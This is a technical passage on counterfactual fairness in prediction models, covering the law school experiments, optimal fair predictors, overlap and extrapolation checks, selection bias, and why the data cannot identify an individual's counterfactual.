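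To test the two unfair predictors for counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the survey and used it to generate students, first with their original race and sex and then with a different race or sex. They compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race clearly shifted the full model's predictions and shifted the unaware model's predictions somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted effects of sex on grades and exam scores were very small.

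An obvious objection is that a method will do well on data simulated from its own assumptions. Kusner and colleagues call this criticism unwarranted because researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold, theory already justifies the algorithm for an unlimited population, and the experiment was meant to show how it behaves with a finite sample. This reasonably defends the experiment as a test of the algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that Fair K would treat actual law students fairly, which would require the knowledge model to be right. Comparing whole distributions is also a weak check on a criterion about individuals, because gains for some students can hide losses for others.

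Later researchers have repeated the comparison with their own versions of the data. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also included a predictor that predicts the same grade for every student. The table shows the RMSE of the three main predictors in each study.

| Study | All features | Without protected attributes | Latent knowledge (Fair K) |
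|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Kim and Kim, linear regression | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.883 | 0.917 | 0.904 |

The constant prediction had an error of 0.940, so even Tian and colleagues' full model reduced it by only 6 percent. First-year grades are hard to predict from these features, and a small increase in error can erase much of a model's improvement over the constant prediction.

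Studies differ on whether Fair K is less accurate than an unaware model. Tian and colleagues found it more accurate, and so did Kim and Kim when they used random forests, which combine many decision trees (0.75 against 0.77). This may be because Fair K uses race and sex to interpret the scores before discarding them, as the fair insurer did with red cars.

Tian and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of predictions moved when they changed the protected attribute. The distance was 82.7 for the full model, 12.4 for the unaware model and 4.0 for Fair K. Their own method, which adds a background variable that influences the protected attribute, had a distance of 3.9 and an RMSE of 0.902, both within the margin of error of Fair K's.

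### The most accurate fair predictor

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when A affects Y. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculated the smallest possible loss under two assumptions. The first is that A and U are independent. The second, invertibility, is that within each group every value of U gives a different X, so X and A determine U. Each person then has exactly one set of counterfactual features, x'.

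Let m(x, a) be the most accurate prediction without any fairness constraint, which is the average outcome among people with features x in group a. With two groups, the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is

Ŷ(x, a) = P(A = a) × m(x, a) + P(A = a') × m(x', a').

In practice, one runs an ordinary model on both the person's actual record and her counterfactual record, then averages the two results, weighting each by the corresponding group's share of the population.

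The proof takes one value of U at a time. Each value corresponds to two possible records, one in each group, and a fair predictor must give both the same number. Under squared error, the best number is the average of the two unconstrained predictions, weighted by how often each record occurs. Because U is independent of A, those weights are each group's share of the population. The same average is best under cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities.

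In the earlier university example, the unconstrained prediction is 3U + 2 in group 1 and 3U in group 0. With groups of equal size, the formula gives 3U + 1, the same fair predictor found there. If only a tenth of the students belonged to group 1, it would give 3U + 0.2. Predictions would fall by 1.8 for group 1 and rise by 0.2 for group 0. The smaller group's predictions change more because they have less weight in the average.

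For squared error, Zhou and colleagues prove that the unavoidable increase in average error is

P(A = 0) × P(A = 1) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²].

The term being squared is the difference that group makes to the expected outcome of people with the same background. In the university example the difference is 2, so the increase is 0.25 × 2² = 1 with equal groups and 0.09 × 2² = 0.36 when one group is a tenth of the population. For the insurer the difference is zero, because race has no effect on accidents. For classification with cross-entropy, the increase equals the information that A provides about Y once U is known. No counterfactually fair predictor can achieve a smaller increase while the two assumptions hold.

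With unlimited data and U independent of A, the weighted average of the two predictions in Zhou and colleagues' formula equals E[Y | U], the best prediction from U alone. FairLearning would find the same predictor with enough data and a flexible enough g, although Zhou and colleagues present their formula as an improvement on predicting from U. Any advantage in an experiment must therefore come from estimation. Averaging two predictions reduces random error, and the method can reuse an existing model without retraining it.

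In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on four artificial datasets, every method received the true U and the true counterfactuals. Predicting from U and averaging were both perfectly fair, and averaging had the lower error. When they added random noise to the counterfactuals, averaging remained the best method on both fairness and error. When the noise also had a small constant bias, predicting from U was sometimes fairer.

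Real data contain no true counterfactuals to test against, so Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network on the law school records and used it to simulate students whose counterfactuals were known. Sex was the protected attribute. The methods under test were not given the counterfactuals and had to estimate them. A version of averaging had lower error and smaller counterfactual differences than predicting from the background variables U. An unconstrained model had the lowest error and the largest differences. Zhou and colleagues plot these results without error bars, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable averaging's advantage is.

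That version differs from the basic formula in its training data. An ordinary model is reliable only for people similar to those in its training data, and estimated counterfactual records may not resemble anyone in the other group. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the estimated records to the training set and give each one the outcome of the real person it came from. They also bound the effect of poor estimates. If the estimated features are never more than ε from the true ones, and the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the average difference between a person's two predictions is at most Lε. The bound is useful only if ε is known, which requires knowing the true counterfactuals.

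### Accuracy when the noise is redrawn

The averaging formula requires each person to have a single counterfactual. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives the corresponding result for a model that keeps a student's ability but redraws the remaining noise in her features. The paper assumes that ability can be recovered from her features and group. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability, meaning that at each level of ability, predictions must have the same distribution in every group.

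The most accurate fair predictor takes the unconstrained prediction for a student and finds its rank among the predictions for students in her group with the same ability. It then finds the prediction at that rank for students of that ability in each group and averages these predictions, weighted by group size. If the median prediction at her ability is 2.6 in one group and 3.0 in the other, and the groups are equally large, a student at the median of either group receives a prediction of 2.8.

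Ability varies continuously, so the method sorts students into bands of similar ability. Wide bands group students of different ability, but narrow bands contain too few students to estimate the ranks. At the best width, the guaranteed limit on unfairness is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many students.

The 2026 paper tests the method on Black and white students in the law school data, with ability inferred from the Level 2 model. Fair K's RMSE was 8.6 percent higher than an unconstrained model's, and it removed more than 99.8 percent of the measured unfairness. The rank method's RMSE was 5.4 percent higher than the unconstrained model's, and it removed about 99 percent of the unfairness. A third method, which enforced demographic parity without regard to ability, had an RMSE 5.2 percent higher than the unconstrained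 model's and removed 91 percent.

These figures depend on how ability was inferred. When a neural network replaced the Level 2 model, the rank method increased the error by only 0.2 percent, but 77 percent of the original gap between Black and white students' predictions remained, compared with 0.15 percent under the Level 2 model. Perhaps the network's measure of ability reflected much of the difference between the groups, which the method would then treat as legitimate. The paper warns that bias may persist if inferred ability still contains information about the protected attribute.

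## When changing the group leads outside the observed data

Zhou and colleagues' averaging formula applies an ordinary prediction model to the record a person would have had in the other group. If that record is unlike any in the other group, there may have been no data to check the causal model for such records, and the prediction model may not have been trained on similar ones.

The causal model can fail without the predictor failing, and vice versa. FairLearning predicts from the background variables, U, and from features that A does not affect. It therefore never has to score a counterfactual record, but it depends on the causal model to infer U. An auditor who changes only the group field in a file uses no causal model, but may give the predictor a record unlike anything in its training data.

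### When the counterfactual stays within the other group

Suppose that X = f(A, U), that this equation is right, and that A is unconfounded, so U has the same distribution in every group. An applicant in group a with background u has features f(a, u), and in group a' she would have had f(a', u). Anyone in group a' who shares her background has exactly those features. If U is continuous, nobody shares it exactly, but the same reasoning applies to whole distributions. Let X(a') stand for the features a person would have in group a'. Then

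P(X(a') = x | A = a) = P(X = x | A = a').

The left side is the distribution of counterfactual features for people in group a, and the right side is the distribution of actual features for people in group a'. Since the two distributions are equal, a person's counterfactual features lie within the support of the other group with probability one. Fawkes and colleagues derive the equality from ignorability, the condition that X(a) is independent of A for every a. Randomized trials satisfy this condition by design.

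A person's counterfactual score can fall outside the range of their own group and still be within the observed data. Suppose scores follow X = 10A + U, where A is the group and U is the person's background, which ranges from 0 to 100 in both groups. Scores then range from 0 to 100 in group 0 and from 10 to 110 in group 1. An applicant in group 0 who scored 95 would have scored 105 in group 1. Nobody in group 0 has scored 105, but people in group 1 with her background have.

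Some models also contain recorded features that A does not affect, such as the neighborhood in the example about firing teachers. These stay the same when a person's group changes, so the argument requires that both groups occur at her value of the feature (overlap) and that U be independent of A among people who share that value.

This result is limited in two ways. Support is a property of the population, so a value can be in the support and still be so rare that no dataset contains it. A computed counterfactual that falls within the other group's support can also be wrong, because different counterfactual values for the same person can be compatible with the same two group distributions.

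### Equations that overshoot

Suppose exam scores in group 0 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while scores in group 1 have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. A modeler notices the 20-point gap and writes X = 20A + U. Under this model, an applicant in group 0 who scored 75 would have scored 95 in group 1.

Her own score of 75 is 2.5 standard deviations above her group's mean, but her counterfactual score of 95 is five standard deviations above the mean of group 1. If scores are normally distributed, about 6 in 1,000 members of group 0 score 75 or more, while fewer than one in 3 million members of group 1 score 95 or more. Less extreme applicants have the same problem. Nearly a third of group 0 scores more than 10 points from its mean, and the shift puts all of them more than two standard deviations from the mean of group 1, a range that contains only about 5 percent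 of that group.

The model's assumptions contradict the data, so the favourable case does not cover it. If the groups differed only by a shift of 20 points, their scores would have equal spreads. But U = X − 20A has a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 5 in the other, so it cannot be independent of A. A modeler who compared the residuals in the two groups would see this and could change the model to rescale the spread as well.

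Errors in the tails are much harder to detect. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 10, so the shift of 20 fits well, but group 1's advantage shrinks for the strongest people, with each point of U above 70 adding only half a point to a score in group 1. The applicant who scored 75 would then have scored 92.5 in group 1 instead of 95. In a sample with 200 members of group 1, only about five have a U above 70, and the change lowers the group's average by about 0.04 points. That average is uncertain by about 0.7 points, so comparing averages would not reveal the error, even though an admissions office particularly needs the equation to be right for high scorers.

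### Backgrounds and features found in only one group

If U depends on A, some backgrounds may not occur in one of the groups. Let X = 10A + U again, with U between 0 and 100 in group 0 but only between 0 and 60 in group 1. An applicant in group 0 with a U of 80 gets a counterfactual score of 90, although nobody in group 1 scores above 70. This equation may fit everyone in both groups perfectly, but then so would one in which the ten-point advantage disappears above a U of 60, and the applicant's counterfactual score would then be 80. More data from the same population could not show which equation is right.

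Some recorded features can also occur in only one group. *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) gives the example of male professional football players, who have no female matches in data on wages. Whether they cause a problem for counterfactual fairness depends on what the criterion holds fixed. Under Definition 5, if sex affects occupation, a male footballer's occupation changes along with his sex. The model would have to infer what job he would have had as a woman, which could be a common one. Under the path-dependent version, someone may choose to hold occupation at its actual value. The comparison would then require a female footballer, but there are none in the data.

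The path-dependent version often needs more overlap than the original definition. In the Berkeley example, it holds the department fixed while changing the applicant's sex. If only men had applied to some department, we could not tell from the admissions records how that department would have treated a woman.

### Selection into the data

Groups with the same backgrounds in the general population can have different backgrounds in a dataset, because people rarely enter a dataset at random. Suppose that background U is evenly spread between 0 and 100 in both groups, that a person in group A (0 or 1) scores X = 10A + U, and that a school has records only of people who scored at least 60. The records then include members of group 0 with a U of at least 60 and members of group 1 with a U of at least 50. The average recorded score is 80 in group 0 and 85 in group 1, so the effect of group appears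 to be 5 points when it is actually 10.

A person in group 1 who scored 66 has a U of 56. In group 0 he would have scored 56 and would not be in the records. A modeler who subtracts the apparent gap instead gets 61, which is well within the recorded range of group 0. Selection has put the true counterfactual outside the data, but the modeler can't tell this from the estimate.

Fawkes and colleagues analyze this problem for birth sex. They accept ignorability as an approximation for a whole country, since sex at birth is close to random, but not for race, which is correlated from birth with family circumstances such as parents' education. They then consider a model fitted to selected data that assumes independent background variables and no outside causes of A. They prove that such a model can recover the true counterfactuals only if ignorability also holds among the selected people.

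Fawkes and colleagues doubt this for law school applicants, because it implies that every man who applied would still have finished college and taken the entrance exam if he had been born female. They ask the reader to imagine the same data in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education. Most men in college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so their counterfactual records would have no grade-point average.

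They describe three situations in which ignorability could still hold. The data might cover the whole population, as in a census. Selection might be unrelated to the features and the protected attribute, as in a random sample. Or selection might depend on them with effects that cancel exactly, which they find hard to argue for in any fairness problem.

The cancellation condition leads to a test of ignorability that compares two ratios for people in one group who have the same features. The first ratio is their chance of being selected divided by their group's overall selection rate. The second is the chance they would have had if they had belonged to the other group, divided by that group's overall selection rate. Ignorability holds only if the two ratios are equal for every combination of features.

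The Adult census dataset fails this test. Its creators kept people who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman in the census who met the rules was certain to be included, but women overall were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included. To satisfy the condition, the same woman would have needed a probability of about 2.1 of being included had she been a man, which is impossible. Any model of the kind Fawkes and colleagues consider must therefore give some wrong counterfactuals on Adult. They point out that two published experiments on path-dependent fairness used this dataset and relied on assumptions that the result contradicts.

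The corresponding ratios are about 0.75 for the law school survey and 0.42 for the German Credit loan dataset. An analyst would have to find a type of woman whose chance of selection exceeded the ratio. This is easy if a fixed rule guarantees inclusion and hard otherwise. Failing to find one would not be evidence that ignorability holds.

One could try to save the fitted model by reinterpreting its counterfactuals in one of two ways, but each has a problem. The first is to apply them only to people who would have entered the dataset in either group. Fawkes and colleagues reply that nobody can say who those people are. They compare this to a medical trial in which some patients die before the end and nobody knows who would have survived under both treatments. The second is to change a person's sex only at the moment of application. Earlier grades and test scores should then not change either,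 so the causal model is unnecessary.

### The applicant with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues also argue that ignoring selection can produce unfair predictions. In their example, the protected attribute is a disability that, on average, halves the time a person can work or study. Someone with the disability who finishes college and does well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. A model that assumes ignorability gives such applicants the counterfactual scores of average applicants without the disability, so a predictor based on it treats them as average.

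Silva answers that a counterfactually fair predictor does recognize them. Suppose two applicants have the same score, x, but only one has the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's score. Then the applicant with the disability would have scored at least x without it, and the other would have scored at most x with it. If the prediction rises with both of a person's possible scores, the applicant with the disability must receive a prediction at least as high as the other's.

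The school with the cutoff of 60 shows that both arguments can be right. Let group 0 be the people with the disability, which lowers their scores by 10 points, and let the predictor average each person's two possible scores. If one applicant from each group scored 70, the correct averages are 75 for the applicant with the disability and 65 for the other. The model fitted to the selected records, where the effect appears to be only 5 points, gives 72.5 and 67.5. This ranks the applicants in the order Silva predicts, but the difference between them is 5 points instead of 10.

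The typical applicant with the disability scored 80 and would have scored 90 without it. The fitted model estimates that she would have scored 85, the average among applicants without the disability, so it corrects her score by 5 points instead of 10. This is the kind of error Fawkes and colleagues fear. Silva's argument concerns the order of two people with equal scores and does not fix the size of the correction. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important, and adds that it often changes between training and use, which harms predictions whether or not fairness is a concern.

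### Small groups and combinations of attributes

Even with perfect overlap in the population, a sample can have large gaps. A racial group that made up 1 percent of the law school survey's 21,790 students would have about 218 members. If half were women, the top 1 percent of those 109 women would be about one person. A model that assigns counterfactual features at that level, or predicts from them, relies on data from other people.

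Adding features quickly makes this worse. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, imagine data with ten variables, each divided into ten ranges. Filling every combination once would take 10 billion observations. Real features are correlated, so many combinations never occur, but a change of group can produce exactly those combinations. Protecting several attributes together also splits the same number of people into more groups.

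Statisticians therefore often treat overlap as a matter of degree. In *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) count a subgroup as violating positivity if it never or too rarely receives one of the treatments under study. The usual check is to estimate the propensity score, here P(A = a | X = x), and discard people whose score is close to 0 or 1. For example, if 99.9 percent of people with certain features belong to group 0, a sample of 1,000 such people would contain about one member of group 1.

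Discarding people by score does not show what kinds of people were removed. Ter-Minassian and colleagues prefer to split people by their recorded features with a decision tree and flag the branches where one group is nearly absent. The analyst can then describe the people the results do not cover in terms such as age or occupation.

### Records in which only the group changes

The flip test avoids the causal model by changing only the recorded group. If A affects any of the other features, the resulting record is not the person's counterfactual record. It also may not describe anybody. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which audits credit decisions, gives the example of changing an applicant's race but keeping the zip code. Where neighborhoods are segregated, the resulting combination rarely or never occurs.

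Flipping and shifting fail in different places. The table uses the first pair of exam distributions, with means of 50 and 70 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. Distances are in standard deviations from the mean of the group a person moves to.

| Actual record | After the 20-point shift | After changing only the group |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, score 50 | 70, at the mean | 50, 4 below |
| Group 0, score 75 | 95, 5 above | 75, 1 above |
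| Group 1, score 70 | 50, at the mean | 70, 2 above |
| Group 1, score 80 | 60, 1 above | 80, 3 above |

If only the label changes, the average member of group 0 becomes a very rare member of group 1. But the strong applicant with a 75, whom the shift sends far outside the data, becomes an ordinary member of group 1. So with one feature, flipping the label sometimes keeps a person closer to the observed data than shifting does. The main weakness of flipping appears with many features, because the old values still reflect the old group in every field.

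Some software tests search for such records deliberately. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, a tool that searches for inputs where changing only the protected attributes changes a neural network's output. The condition applies to every possible input, inside or outside the observed data. On a network trained on the Adult dataset, with 90 possible combinations of protected attributes, HyFair found about 2,245 such inputs. In the worst case, the 90 versions of one record fell into 19 distinct output levels.

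A guarantee that covers every input is appealing because a deployed system will eventually be used on unusual people. But a violation found by search is weaker evidence of how the system treats its actual applicants. Training does little or nothing to make the network's outputs sensible for records that never occur, so its behavior there may be arbitrary and may not have harmed anyone. An auditor could check how many real people resemble each offending record to distinguish violations likely to affect applicants from those that are not.

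*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* compares each person with a real person from the other group who has similar financial features, instead of with a flipped version of their own record. This keeps the predictor's inputs within the observed data. However, the match is a different individual, and the paper does not claim that the comparison is causally valid.

### How disagreement can grow with distance

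Political scientists have studied the same problem for questions about countries. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, note that a fitted model will return an answer for any input. In a linear model where each year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, 50 more years would add $50,000. Confidence intervals widen away from the data, but they are calculated on the assumption that the model is right, which nobody can check where there are no data.

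King and Zeng prove a bound on how much the predictions of two fitted models, g₁ and g₂, can differ. Let X* be the center of the data, or of a large cluster of data near the counterfactual x. They assume that the models give about the same prediction at X*, and that g₁ changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and g₂ by at most L₂.

The difference between the models at x has three parts:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)].

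The first bracket is at most L₁ times the distance from X* to x, the second is at most L₂ times that distance, and the third is close to zero. The disagreement is therefore at most about

(L₁ + L₂) × distance from X* to x.

Suppose two models predict first-year grades from exam scores in group 1 and agree at the mean score of 70. One model's prediction rises by 0.04 grade points per exam point, the other's by 0.02. The bound on their disagreement is (0.04 + 0.02) × 10 = 0.6 grade points at a score of 80, and 0.06 × 25 = 1.5 at the shifted score of 95. Because both predictions rise, the actual disagreement is only 0.2 and 0.5. The bound is an upper limit that also covers models whose predictions move in opposite directions, so a large bound does not show that two models diverge.

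The bound assumes a function without jumps, so it does not apply directly to random forests, whose predictions change in steps. This is no reason to trust forests beyond the observed data, because a standard forest repeats a constant prediction past the last data point, and nothing in the data supports that choice either.

The same reasoning applies to the causal model if its equations satisfy the assumptions, because f(a', u) is also a fitted function. If group a' has no backgrounds near u, two equations that fit that group equally well can give different counterfactual features. The prediction model may then add its own error.

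### The convex-hull and Gower-distance checks

King and Zeng offer two ways to tell whether a counterfactual is far from the data. Neither requires fitting a model or knowing the outcome.

The first uses the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between them. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value. With two, it is a polygon around the points. A counterfactual inside the hull requires interpolation, and one outside it requires extrapolation. Computing the hull is impractical with many variables, so King and Zeng check only whether the counterfactual lies inside it. A point is inside if it equals a weighted average of the data rows with no negative weights, which linear programming can check in seconds.

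When the two groups are coded A = 0 and A = 1, a weighted average of records can have A = 1 only if all the weight is on people in group 1. So if this check includes A as a column, a record moved to group 1 passes only if its other features lie in the hull of group 1 alone.

The second check uses Gower distance, which is the difference between two records on each variable, divided by that variable's range in the data and then averaged over the variables. If exam scores span 50 points and grade-point averages span 2, two students who differ by 20 points and by 0.4 have a Gower distance of (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. King and Zeng suggest calculating the share of observations whose distance from the counterfactual is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. This check can identify a record that is inside the hull but in an empty region.

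Their main application works like a flip test. They took data on 5,814 country-years and switched each full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, leaving all other variables unchanged. Only 28.4 percent of the altered records fell inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 fell inside, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects. About a quarter of the data lay near a democratic Hungary in 1989, and almost none lay near a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

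### Criticism of the checks

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, argued that both checks are too severe. In their simulations, the checks indicated more extrapolation as the number of observations fell relative to the number of variables, even when the simulated data posed no risk of extrapolation. Many political science datasets would therefore fail the checks because they are small.

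King and Zeng replied that the two sides define extrapolation differently. Their critics don't consider a point an extrapolation if it lies within the support of the population they assume produced the data. If that population is normally distributed, its support is the entire number line, so no point is ever an extrapolation. King and Zeng judge extrapolation against the observed data alone. They reran the simulation and measured the average distance from each point to its nearest match in the other group. This distance grew with fewer observations and more variables, so in their view the checks were detecting a real scarcity of close matches.

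The reply is persuasive on this point, and the exam example shows why it matters for fairness. If scores in group 1 are normally distributed, a score of 95 is in the group's support, even though there might be no one among millions of members who scored that high. But the critics are right that a failed check does not establish an error. A modeler with good reason to trust an equation can use it beyond the data. The failed check shows only that this reason must come from something other than the data.

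In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, King and Zeng (2007) answered other, earlier objections. Philip Schrodt observed that a point just outside the hull can be nearer to most of the data than a point in a hole inside it. King and Zeng had already made this point themselves. They consider the case rare and use Gower distance to detect it. Schrodt also noted that outliers stretch the hull. King and Zeng agree that an outlier can make an extrapolation look like an interpolation, but they assume that analysts have already removed outliers, which is awkward when the outliers are real people with unusual records. Schrodt suggested using the variance of the prediction error at the point in question instead, but this does not help, because calculating it assumes the regression model is correct.

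James Morrow objected that theory can guide an inference where data cannot. King and Zeng accept this, but doubt that many theories in their field are precise enough to supply an equation. Theories of how race or sex affects exam scores seem open to the same doubt.

### How much overlap real data have

Direct measurements of overlap are scarce. Published figures for racial or sex groups are hard to find even for Adult, COMPAS and the law school survey, which researchers have used in many fairness experiments. The most thorough measurement comes from labor economics. In *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021) used a Swiss survey of more than 1.7 million employees to look for men comparable to each woman on features such as age, education, occupation, industry and working hours.

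Strittmatter and Wunsch found that 89 percent of women in the private sector and 70 percent in the public sector lacked comparable men on at least one of these features. They had already removed people for whom they expected very little overlap, including 70,052 employees who worked less than a fifth of full-time hours. In the private sector, 23 percent of women but under 3 percent of men worked in occupations where more than three quarters of employees are women. When they restricted the comparison to women with comparable men, their estimates of the unexplained pay gap fell by 6 to 50 percent, depending on the method and on how strictly they required comparability.

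These figures concern comparisons that hold occupation, hours and the other features fixed. Flip tests and path-dependent fairness also hold them fixed, so the figures are a warning for both. They are less relevant to Definition 5, under which a woman's occupation and hours may change along with her sex. Other datasets could have more overlap than this one, which has detailed records on each employee. But a dataset with fewer features would seem to overlap better simply because it records fewer differences.

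An analyst who finds poor overlap can restrict the question to people who have comparable counterparts in the other group. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) proposes a fairness measure of this kind, the average effect of A on predictions in the "overlap population", meaning people whose features make membership in either group reasonably likely. Each person's weight depends on the propensity score. The weight is usually the person's estimated probability of belonging to the other group, so someone whose features occur almost only in their own group gets almost no weight.

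The result is more reliable, but it is an average over a different population, and the people it leaves out may have the most at stake. Male footballers earn far more than the average woman, so an analysis that drops them misses part of the pay gap. *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* keeps them by splitting the gap into a part among comparable workers and separate parts for unmatched men and unmatched women. A fairness audit could likewise report how many people it could not assess and who they are. For any one of those people, the options King and Zeng list are to collect data closer to the counterfactual, find a theory strong enough to choose between models, or report the uncertainty. Collecting more data helps only if such people exist. If a lender has never had an applicant from group 1 with a certain background, it can't learn from its own records how someone with that background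 would have fared in group 1.

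## Why the data cannot fix an individual's counterfactual

Suppose a school has unlimited records, members of both groups at every relevant background, and a correct causal graph in which A is unconfounded. The school then doesn't need to extrapolate, and it knows that if the members of group 0 had been in group 1, their scores would have had the same distribution as those of group 1's actual members. But it still can't tell which member of group 0 would have had which score.

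An individual's counterfactual depends on how their features under one group relate to their features under the other. This relation is called the cross-world dependence, and the data cannot determine it because we never observe the same person's features under both groups.

### One applicant and many possible scores

Silva shows the problem with a single feature that is normally distributed in each group. His construction can be applied to the earlier exam scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in group 0, and a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 1. Each person has two potential scores, X(0) and X(1), and the school sees only the one for the person's actual group. Let

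X(0) = 50 + 10U₀ and X(1) = 70 + 5U₁,

where U₀ and U₁ both follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation r. The pair (U₀, U₁) makes up the person's background.

An applicant in group 0 scored 75, so her U₀ is 2.5. Given that value, her U₁ has a mean of 2.5r and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Her score in group 1 therefore has a mean of 70 + 12.5r and a standard deviation of 5√(1 − r²).

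| r | Mean of her score in group 1 | Standard deviation | Middle 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 | 0 | 82.5 |
| 0.9 | 81.25 | 2.2 | 77.0 to 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.25 | 4.3 | 67.8 to 84.7 |
| 0 | 70 | 5 | 60.2 to 79.8 |
| −1 | 57.5 | 0 | 57.5 |

Every row fits the data equally well, because r has no effect on the distribution of scores in either group. Estimating a correlation requires pairs of values, and each person supplies only one. Testing more students makes the estimates of the means and standard deviations more precise but never produces a pair. If a Bayesian analyst gives r a prior that is independent of the other parameters, the posterior for r will equal that prior, however large the sample.

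The scores 57.5 and 82.5 are each 2.5 standard deviations from the mean of group 1, just as her own score is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean of group 0, so the disagreement does not come from the tails.

If r = 1, whatever put her ahead in group 0 would have put her equally far ahead in group 1. If r = 0, the qualities that raise scores in one group do not affect scores in the other. If r = −1, the best students in one group would have been the worst in the other, which is hard to believe. Values such as 0.5 or 0.9 are much easier to believe, because members of one group may face obstacles that stop only some of them, or part of the score may be luck that would have been different in the other group.

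Measuring an additional trait can narrow the possibilities. For instance, if a trait unaffected by group membership had a correlation of 0.8 with scores in both groups, and all the variables were jointly normal, r would have to be at least 0.28. Such traits are scarce when the protected attribute is race or sex.

### A predictor that is fair at only one value of r

Suppose the school uses the standardized score as its prediction, Ŷ = (X − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the applicant's own group. The applicant who scored 75 gets a prediction of 2.5. These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds at every value of r.

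In group 1, her prediction would have had a mean of 2.5r and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Counterfactual fairness requires that prediction to be 2.5 with probability one, which happens only when r = 1. When r = −1, it would have been −2.5.

A person's prediction can still change with their group when the correlation r is close to 1. The root-mean-square change across the population is √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations, which is 0.45 at r = 0.9 and 0.14 at r = 0.99.

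If r lies strictly between −1 and 1, the only fair fixed formulas in X and A give everyone the same prediction. The applicant could have had any score in group 1, so a fair formula would have to give all those scores the prediction she gets now. The same is true of every other applicant. At r = −1, a useful fair formula exists, but it gives the best students in group 0 the same predictions as the worst in group 1.

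### Two models of the same salaries

Plečko and Bareinboim prove (Proposition 4) that if A affects the outcome through at least one other feature, observational data do not identify the effect of A on the outcome for an individual, or for people with a given X and A. This holds even when the analyst knows the whole causal graph and the background variables are independent of one another. Predictors that use only features A does not affect avoid this problem, because they are fair in every model with that graph.

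Their example uses the startup salaries again, where A = 1 for men, performance was X = −A + U₁ and salary was Y = A + X + U₂. The direct effect of sex on salary cancels its effect through performance, so everyone earns what they would have earned as a member of the other sex.

The alternative model keeps the salary equation and changes the one for performance to

X = −A + (−1)^A × U₁.

A woman's performance is still U₁, but a man's is now −1 − U₁ instead of −1 + U₁. Because U₁ is standard normal, and so symmetric around zero, men's performance has the same distribution as before. The graph and the distribution of the data are also the same.

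Consider a woman with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0, who performs at 1 and earns 1:

| Model | Her performance as a man | Her salary as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative | −2 | −1 |

In the alternative model, she would have earned 2 less as a man, and a woman with U₁ = −1 would have earned 2 more. The salaries are therefore counterfactually unfair to almost everyone in this model but fair in the other, and no amount of payroll data could show which model is right.

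In Silva's terms, the original model has r = 1 and the alternative has r = −1. The salaries fail the criterion at any correlation r below 1, so the failure does not require r = −1, which a skeptic could dismiss because it implies that the best women would have made the worst men. If r were 0.8, changing a person's sex would change their salary by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.63, nearly half that of the salaries themselves.

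The data can still be evidence against counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of the Berkeley admissions without hidden common causes, so a clear violation of parity refutes counterfactual fairness under that model. Satisfying parity does not confirm counterfactual fairness, since men's and women's salaries in the startup example have the same distribution in both models.

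### Why an experiment would not settle the matter

Even if researchers could assign group membership at birth by tossing a coin, r would remain unknown, because each participant would still grow up in only one group. The researchers would learn only how scores are distributed under each assignment. In the exam example, the school already has these two distributions in its records, because A is unconfounded.

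*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes a case in which experiments find no effect. Suppose a person's group A and an unobserved factor U are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the person passes a test if A and U match. Half of each group passes, and half of all people would pass if researchers put everyone in group 0 or everyone in group 1. Yet changing any one person's group would reverse that person's result. In a second model, a person passes if U is 1, whatever their group. The pass rates are the same as in the first model in every experiment, but changing a person's group would never change their result.

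Such cases are typical. For almost every causal model, data from one level do not determine the answer to every question at the next level, a result Bareinboim and colleagues call the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. In one such exception, A is unconfounded and everyone in group 1 passes, so anyone in group 0 would also have passed in group 1.

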